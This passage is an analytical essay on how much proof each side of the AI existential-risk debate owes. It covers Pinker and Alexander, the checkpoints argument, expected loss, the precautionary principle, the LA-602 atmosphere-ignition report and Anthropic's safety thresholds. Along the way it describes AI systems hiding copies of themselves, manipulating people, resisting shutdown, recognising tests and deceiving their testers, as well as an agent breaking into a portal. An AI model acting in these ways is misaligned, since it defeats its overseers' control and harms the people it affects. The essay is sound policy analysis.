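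Cappelen and colleagues say openly that their approach puts the burden of proof on sceptics. That is fair to deniers, but less fair to people who merely doubt the proponents' case, since they have not claimed that any of the stories is true. In 1950 nobody could have explained how the world would get through the next 75 years without a nuclear war. Anyone who called the danger negligible would have been wrong, but the lack of an explanation was not a reason to expect a war.

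### Pinker and Alexander

The psychologist Steven Pinker has been one of the best-known critics of the existential risk argument since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander, annoyed by some of Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), arguing that debates reward clever put-downs and do little to find the truth. He also stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", including the one in which an AI uses our bodies as raw material for paperclips.

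"Preposterous" is a stronger word than "unproven", so Pinker needs reasons to expect safety as well as reasons for doubt. He has offered four main arguments across the letter and his earlier writing.

One of Pinker's objections is that intelligence is not a single quantity that rises from mice through people to an all-knowing machine. He says any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that this is all he needs for his argument. He points to a dispute with Pinker in 2022 over GPT-3's failure to say how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and add another. Alexander predicted that larger models would get such questions right and Pinker doubted it, but GPT-4 answered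 them easily. Alexander also cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on tests as different as grammar and programming.

Alexander also repeats a joke that some researchers made in 2017. By Pinker's reasoning, no machine could be larger than a person, because size has many dimensions and a snake is longer than a person but not as tall. Yet a cruise ship is plainly larger than a person. AI is still worse than people at some things, but Alexander expects that to end if it keeps improving.

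Pinker could reply, as Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* argues, that test scores do not show that intelligence comes in amounts, so nobody can extend a straight line from "preschooler" to "high schooler" to predict what comes next. This is a fair criticism of forecasts that work that way. But the argument for existential risk needs AI to become better than people at whatever it takes to gain power, and we could judge that without a unit of intelligence, just as we can see that the ship is larger without deciding how to measure it. Alexander has the stronger argument here, although Pinker is still right that even a superior system would need experiments.

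Pinker's second argument is that doom stories confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. His third, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), is a complaint about method: people who worry about AI start with a couple of assumptions and keep adding "one dubious assumption after another". If both arguments are right, proponents have not shown that AI will seek power, but it might still do so for reasons nobody has thought of.

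Only the fourth is mainly a reason to expect safety. In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent, all-powerful computer is not to build one, and he trusted engineers to test what they made. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on the letter, he still thinks the remedy is careful safety engineering, with independent oversight, accountability and human control. He also admits, according to the report, that he underestimated how capable language models would become and did not foresee how recklessly companies would release them. The second admission makes his argument that engineers will be careful much weaker, because he now agrees that their employers have been reckless.

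Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) opens with the ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander helped write, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker notes that Alexander puts the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three, and that the authors' most likely year, 2027, was six weeks away. But 2027 was their most likely year for AI to reach human level, and the passage Pinker quotes sets the killing in mid-2030.

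Pinker dismisses Alexander's figures as "moods with decimal points", and Robbins (2026) awards him a point for the phrase in a satire, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. Pinker may be right that the figures are too precise. But "preposterous" is also a judgement of probability, and leaving out the number does not make it any better supported. Robbins also notices how much the two men agree, since both think that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it.

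### Objections that already have replies

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) offers a way to tell whether an objection still counts. He describes arguments as coming in layers. The bottom layer holds whatever occurs to people when they first think about a subject, the next holds the usual replies, the next holds the replies to those, and so on. He finds it disheartening when people who deny climate change repeat a first-layer argument that anyone could find answered in seconds, but he admits that until recently he did the same with AI. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which his main argument was that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. Nobody released the recording, and Gowers suspects this was partly because he had so little new to say.

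Under Gowers's rule, once an objection has a well-known reply, a sceptic has to answer that reply rather than just repeat the objection. Gowers does not claim to know how large the risk is.

In 2022, for example, Steven Pinker mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination" (quoted in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*). This is a sensible first-layer objection, because evolution made some animals want to dominate others and engineers have no reason to copy that desire.

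The second layer is instrumental convergence, the familiar idea that most goals give a system a reason to stay switched on and gather resources, even if it has no lust for power. Readers discussing Pinker's remark were surprised that he did not mention this idea, and one wondered whether he had come across it.

A sceptic can answer at the third layer. More money and power would help most people with most of their goals too, yet few try to seize a country, because they would probably fail, they care about other things, and what they want does not require it. A system with a limited task and a deadline might likewise gain little from a takeover, and its makers can train it not to resist being switched off. Unlike simply repeating the joke about alpha males, this argument passes the burden back to proponents, who must now explain why training would produce systems ambitious enough for power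 to be worth the trouble.

The rule has limits. A well-known reply can still be bad, and enthusiasts can always produce another layer of replies. Astrologers, for example, have answers to all the obvious objections. A sceptic may also struggle to find out which reply to answer, since, as Barnett and colleagues complain, no single text sets out the standard case. The rule also applies to both sides. A proponent who says only that a superintelligence would outwit us has not got past the first layer of argument either.

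### Three popular objections

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, took three objections that critics often make in the press and wrote them out as premises and conclusions. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a pause in AI development, so they are not neutral, but they set out the objections fairly.

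The *distraction argument* is that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now, such as spreading misinformation and invading privacy. Its proponents say such talk attracts investors, lets technology executives dominate the discussion, and turns companies and politicians towards the distant future. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for this. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. California's governor vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks while signing others about deepfakes. Swoboda and colleagues concede there may be some trade-offs.

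*AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (Korman 2026) offers a newer version of the distraction argument. It argues that when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare portal, the danger was mundane, and that the companies' fixation on a coming "machine god" makes that danger worse. That may be true of some companies, but even a successful distraction argument would show only that people talk about extinction too much, and would give no reason to think extinction is unlikely.

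The *argument from human frailty* is that AI can threaten humanity only if people are careless, greedy or malicious, and that since we already have good reasons to guard against those failings, there is little need to study superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues reply that the first claim is either doubtful or empty. Researchers working separately might create a danger together without any of them being reckless. If we call that frailty too, then every technological disaster comes from frailty, and the claim doesn't help us prevent this one. Finding out which failings matter most would require studying the scenarios that, according to the argument, we can ignore. The argument also includes no evidence that people will overcome their failings.

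The *checkpoints argument* is the only one of the three that gives a reason to expect safety. Before a superintelligence could destroy us, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it reach weapons of mass destruction and then fail to switch it off. They could stop at any of these steps. Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity, because it would depend on us as we depend on plants for oxygen. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested that people would notice if an AI were trying to wipe them out and would turn off the computers. By 2023 he was warning about existential risk, though mainly from misuse.

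Swoboda and colleagues think that the checkpoints after the arrival of superintelligence are nearly worthless, because such a system could break into military networks, manipulate people and hide copies of itself before anyone tried to switch it off. They define superintelligence as far better than people at virtually everything and infer too quickly that it would find a way round each obstacle, which is what sceptics want them to show. Skill at hacking, for example, would not let it use a factory that nobody had built.

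They are more convincing about the checkpoint that comes first, which is refusing to build a dangerous system. To do that, people have to recognise the danger and then get their competitors to refuse as well. New models have often had abilities their makers did not predict, and no leading company joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023.

The argument's conclusion is also too weak, because a denier needs to show that people will stop, not just that they will be *able* to. That means explaining who would intervene at each checkpoint, what evidence would prompt them to, and why they would do so while a competitor carried on.

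## How much proof is needed before acting

Governments and companies have to decide what to do about AI while proponents and sceptics are still arguing about the risk. They may need much less evidence to take a precaution than to believe that a catastrophe is likely, because ignoring a real danger and guarding against a false one can do very different amounts of harm.

Price borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency department tests almost everyone who might be having a heart attack, although many turn out to be fine, because sending home someone who is having one could be fatal. The doctor who orders the tests may well believe that the patient has indigestion. A criminal court lets some guilty people go so that it convicts as few innocent people as possible.

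### Expected loss

An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. A precaution is worth taking if it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs:

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

Here p₀ is the chance of catastrophe without the precaution, p₁ is the chance with it, L is the loss and C is the cost of the precaution. Getting out of bed for a smoke alarm is an easy case because it removes nearly all the danger. Few AI policies would do that, so people who argue for a policy have to show both how large the risk is and how much the policy would lower it.

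Suppose governments could delay advanced AI everywhere by a year. About 62 million people die each year. If AI would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, the delay would result in 6.2 million more deaths. If the loss from extinction is the death of all 8.2 billion people now alive, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.076 percentage points (6.2 million ÷ 8.2 billion).

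| Chance of extinction without the delay | Chance with the delay | Expected lives saved | Worth 6.2 million lives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.9% | 8.2 million | Yes |
| 5% | 4.95% | 4.1 million | No |
| 0.05% | 0% | 4.1 million | No |
| 5% | 5.1% | −8.2 million | No |

Someone who puts the risk at 5% should still reject the delay if it would reduce the risk too little, and should certainly reject it if it would let a less careful developer take the lead, as in the last row. Someone who puts the risk at 0.05% should reject the delay even if it would remove the danger. The share of deaths that AI would prevent is an invented figure, and a smaller share would make the delay easier to justify.

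### Would huge stakes justify anything?

The article in Homeland Security Newswire objects that once such a calculation includes extinction, almost any sacrifice to prevent it becomes tolerable. Philosophers call the extreme version Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to repay you tomorrow by magic. However unlikely you think this is, he can promise a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

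Price replies that the Pascal's mugging objection isn't relevant to AI, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. This is only partly convincing, since a mugger can claim a high probability too, and forecasts of extinction from AI rest mostly on personal judgement. The reply should satisfy someone who already accepts a risk of about 1%, but not a sceptic who puts it at one in a million.

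*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) answers a similar objection, that nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. It replies that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the expected losses cancel out. One could say the same about the rocket for removing Russell's teapot, and about most of Pascal's muggers. But this reply doesn't answer the case about AI, because there are reasons to think that building a superintelligence is more dangerous than not building one.

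The rule is also less restrictive than people fear if L includes only people now alive. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone then amounts to about eight expected deaths, which would not justify stopping an industry. But Ord and colleagues suggest that the loss of all future generations may be the worst part of extinction. Including trillions of possible people makes L so large that even a tiny risk might justify stopping an industry, and the objection becomes serious again. Proponents can avoid this by arguing for precautions that would be worthwhile even if only people now alive counted.

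Price suggests that for AI that could threaten humanity, the highest acceptable risk might be roughly that of a serious accident on a commercial flight, about one in 10 million. He contrasts this with the space shuttle. NASA's managers said they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about one in 100. Two of the shuttle's 135 missions ended in catastrophic failure, so the engineers were much closer. An official figure like one in 100,000 is worth little unless somebody can show how it was reached.

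### The precautionary principle

For a long time, companies in most countries could sell a new chemical until somebody showed it was harmful. A handbook published by CalEPA (2016), California's environmental protection agency, criticizes this approach for treating hazards as innocent until proven guilty and leaving the public to prove the danger.

In January 1998 the Science and Environmental Health Network convened scientists, lawyers and environmental campaigners at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, where they proposed to reverse the burden of proof. The *Wingspread Statement* says that people should take precautions against a threat to health or the environment even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and that "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public," should bear the burden. "Proponent" here means whoever wants to carry out the activity, which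 in this case is the AI company, not the person warning about existential risk.

Sweden and Denmark made the precautionary principle part of their environmental and public health policies, but Hayes (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle*, reports that lawyers still disagreed about what it means and when it applies. The Wingspread version does not specify how serious or likely a threat must be before the burden of proof shifts, or how much evidence of safety would meet that burden.

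The standard criticism of the precautionary principle is that doing nothing also carries risks. After the accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, Germany closed eight reactors within months and replaced part of their output by burning coal, which causes deadly air pollution. A strict version of the principle would forbid both the reactors and the coal. The Wingspread group asked decision-makers to examine all alternatives, including no action, but gave no method for comparing them.

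People whom AI would have cured could also die if it is delayed. Bengio answers that a medical breakthrough that doubled our life expectancy would not be worth a risk that we all die, and that it may be better to cure cancer a bit later. Extinction is permanent, while a delayed cure can still arrive, though too late for some people. Whether a delay is justified depends on how large the risk is and how much the delay would reduce it.

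In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue, by contrast, that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, whose main dangers are familiar ones such as inequality. They would rather reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient. Better defences against hackers and epidemics, for example, would be useful whether or not superintelligence ever arrives, though they might not be enough if it does.

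### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement that applies the precautionary principle to AI. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and the public strongly supports building it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon among the statement's supporters, and Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counts more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

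Stuart Russell, who signed the call for a prohibition on superintelligence, denies that it is a ban in the usual sense. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes him as calling it a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology whose own developers think it might cause extinction. Drug companies face a similar rule, since they have to show that a medicine is safe before they can sell it, but they know which trials to run. Nobody has specified what evidence would produce a consensus about superintelligence, and a few determined dissenters might block a consensus forever. Until somebody describes a test that a developer could pass, the proposal is hard to distinguish from a permanent ban.

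The second condition is public consent, which people could refuse even if experts thought superintelligence was safe. In the institute's poll, 64% of Americans wanted superintelligence to wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That doesn't follow, because a person can want regulation and still want their own country to build it first.

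### What a state may impose

The precautionary principle can conflict with a principle that Narayanan and Kapoor defend, and that resembles a view held by the political philosopher John Rawls, that a state should not restrict people because of beliefs they can reasonably reject. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* applies this principle to a ban on open models, which anybody can download and modify. The ban would mainly burden the people and companies that benefit from such models. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a government could convince them that they should make this sacrifice because of a speculative risk, but they don't object to companies using forecasts of that risk in their own decisions.

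The principle could rule out too much. Governments often have to act on beliefs that reasonable people dispute, as they did when they closed schools in March 2020. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that epidemiologists had data from earlier epidemics and a tested theory of how infections spread. But a government that always waited for evidence that good would be unprepared for the first serious case of a new kind of danger.

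Proponents can partly satisfy the principle by starting from beliefs that sceptics share. Sceptics can accept that nobody has a reliable way to verify an AI system's goals, and that OpenAI's agents broke into another company. Neither belief depends on an estimate of p(doom), and together they seem enough to justify making companies test their models and report accidents. They would hardly justify a worldwide ban on superintelligence, which is far more burdensome and requires further premises that sceptics reject.

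### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that the evidence for AI's risks should meet a high standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies on AI. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that too high a standard can prevent people from ever getting the evidence.

Evidence of danger can stay hidden because companies decide what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of the decisions that had led to it. Companies also have a reason not to write dangers down, because an opposing lawyer could later use the documents in court. Even when evidence is available, it can look good until just before a disaster. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before the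 launch that killed its crew in 1986.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive regulation, and a required nutrition label is process regulation. A lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone the ban, but they argue it is a reason to require the label now. They list 15 process rules for AI, including requirements that developers register their most advanced systems, let outsiders assess the risks, document how to shut the systems down and report serious incidents. The list also includes legal protection for whistleblowers.

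This is a strong argument for collecting information. Casper and colleagues are less convincing when they compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's. They ask readers to guess whether certain quotations are about AI, tobacco or the climate, and point out that five of the 17 researchers had undisclosed ties to industry. Those researchers should have disclosed their ties. But by 1965, when a doctor gave Congress one of the quoted statements, there was already strong evidence that smoking caused cancer. No comparable evidence shows that AI will cause extinction, so asking for more evidence can be reasonable for AI even if it was an excuse in the case of tobacco.

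Casper and colleagues also slightly understate how demanding process rules can be. Registering a model takes only paperwork, but a thorough outside assessment requires access to a company's secrets, and a company cannot report a danger that nobody knows how to measure.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. By July 2025 Bommasani and a larger group were also recommending tests before release, more public disclosure, incident reporting and legal protection for outside researchers. They acknowledged that the tobacco industry had used inconclusive studies to delay regulation, and they suggested agreeing in advance on how governments should respond if particular evidence appears. A sceptic who doubts that an AI system will ever copy itself and resist shutdown could still agree now on what to do if one did. This approach is harder to apply when the evidence might appear too late for any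 response to work.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The physicists of the Manhattan Project faced such a case in 1942. Edward Teller had suggested that an atomic explosion might start nuclear fusion in the air's nitrogen, releasing heat that would make more nitrogen fuse until the whole atmosphere had burned. Nobody could test this safely. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run the risk, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

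The fire could spread only if each newly heated region of air gained energy from fusion faster than it lost energy. Hot air loses energy mainly because its electrons give off radiation, which escapes through the transparent air around it. The physicists therefore had to compare the rates of energy gain and loss at different temperatures.

The best-known version of the calculation is LA-602, a report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in August 1946, a year after the first atomic bomb. When they did not know a figure, they chose one that would make disaster more likely. In one version, for example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei react every time they collide. Even so, the energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature.

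At a little over 100 billion degrees, the energy losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. But no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature. Even if one did, the electrons would pass extra energy to the surrounding light, which would carry it away and stop the reaction. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. They still called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complicated and lacked satisfactory experimental support.

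Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, said in a 1991 interview, published in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that Konopinski's work had settled the question. Others still worried. At the first test in July 1945, the flash lasted so long that James Conant, a chemist who helped to run the project, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire. In 1946 Percy Bridgman, a Nobel prizewinner in another area of physics, feared that an underwater test might ignite the sea, and thought the argument for taking even the slightest risk looked very weak. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances.

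The specialists were satisfied before the test, but a distinguished outsider was still uneasy after it. The public, whose lives were also at stake, knew nothing about the test. The wartime scientists met a high standard of proof, but they both set the standard and judged whether they had met it.

### When the safety argument is wrong

According to one later account, Compton was willing to go ahead if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was below three in a million. A single calculation can hardly establish a figure that low, because the chance of a serious mistake in the calculation is likely to be much greater. Ord and colleagues express this in a formula, in which X is the catastrophe and A means that the safety argument is sound:

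P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The total risk also depends on P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

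Flaws in scientific work are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Weapons physicists also make mistakes. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

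Ord and colleagues apply the formula to the Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva that smashes particles together. Some people feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. If we would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, out of a world population that was then 6.5 billion, the total risk must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a flaw in the safety argument is one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must then be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it overly bold to assume a figure that low without an argument for it.

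Here they may be too demanding. People often give flawed arguments for true conclusions, and a mistake in the proof that a collider is safe does not make the collider dangerous. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) treats the chance of a flawed assessment, perhaps one in 10 or one in 100, as the main part of the ceiling on the collider's risk. That ceiling is correct, but the actual risk could be thousands of times lower. To estimate it, we would have to ask how likely a dangerous black hole seemed before anyone wrote the safety report.

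Several independent arguments are much better than one. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that any black holes would evaporate, and that any that didn't would lose their electric charge only if our physics is wrong. They also argued that if stable, neutral black holes could endanger the Earth, they would already have destroyed stars that we can still see. If three independent arguments each had a one in 100 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million.

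Doubt about an argument raises very low risk estimates, but under the same formula it also lowers the estimates of proponents who are nearly certain of doom. Suppose an argument implies a 99% chance of extinction from superintelligence, but there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk is 5% if it is. The total risk is then about 80%.

### Why AI has no LA-602

Konopinski and his colleagues could assume the worst at each uncertain step and still conclude that the atmosphere was safe. If we assume the worst about a superintelligence, that it wants to kill us and can get past any defence, we have assumed the catastrophe. A safety argument for AI therefore has to rely on realistic assumptions about what a system wants and what it can do, both of which are in dispute.

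The physicists also knew which nuclei were in the air, understood the main forces between them, and could compare the energy gained with the energy lost. AI researchers have no such list of the ways a system might cause a disaster, and no quantity to compare with a threshold. AI models can also recognise a test and change their behaviour, a problem the physicists did not face with nitrogen.

Developers could still combine several arguments, as Giddings and Mangano did. They might argue that a model is too weak to take over, that their monitoring would catch it if it tried, and that its training gave it no tendency to try. If each argument had an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that all three would fail is 0.1%. But suppose there is also a 2% chance that the model can deceive its testers well enough to defeat all three. The chance that all three fail is then about 2.1%, and a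 fourth argument of the same kind would hardly lower it.

The first argument, that the model is too weak, is AI's closest equivalent to LA-602. If a system cannot do something dangerous even when experts try hard to make it, its goals hardly matter. That argument gets harder to make as models improve.

### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

Anthropic's safety policy uses capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protection. The company must apply that protection if a model reaches a threshold, or if Anthropic has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. This puts the burden on Anthropic to show that the model lacks the ability.

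In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its third level of safeguards, although it had not determined that the model needed them. *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. One of these controls limits how fast data can leave the company's computers, so that a thief would need a long time to copy something as large as the model.

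These precautions needed little proof because they imposed a fairly small burden and Anthropic could remove them if it later found that the model was below the threshold. The filters required moderately more computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. The example is less useful for deciding whether anyone should stop building more capable models, because stopping would require a far greater sacrifice and might be hard to reverse if competitors took the lead.

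In 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed another threshold, for AI that automates AI research. But it admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It began publishing reports on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work.

Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its stock market listing that AI-assisted research could advance models faster than the company could develop safety measures for them, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check*. In an amended filing on 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment of the company's research, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

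Anthropic was therefore willing to act on a forecast before it had observed the event. Narayanan and Kapoor's principle allows this, because a company may bind itself for reasons its competitors reject. A legislature that wanted to bind those competitors too would need reasons it could explain to them.

A company can also loosen a burden it has placed on itself. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time its models reached the third. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that the company released Claude Opus 4 without publicly defining the fourth level. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. The revision may have been sensible, but Anthropic wrote the standard, judged its own compliance and then changed it. Outsiders still cannot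 see most of the evidence about how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating, whereas physicists outside the Manhattan Project could eventually check LA-602.
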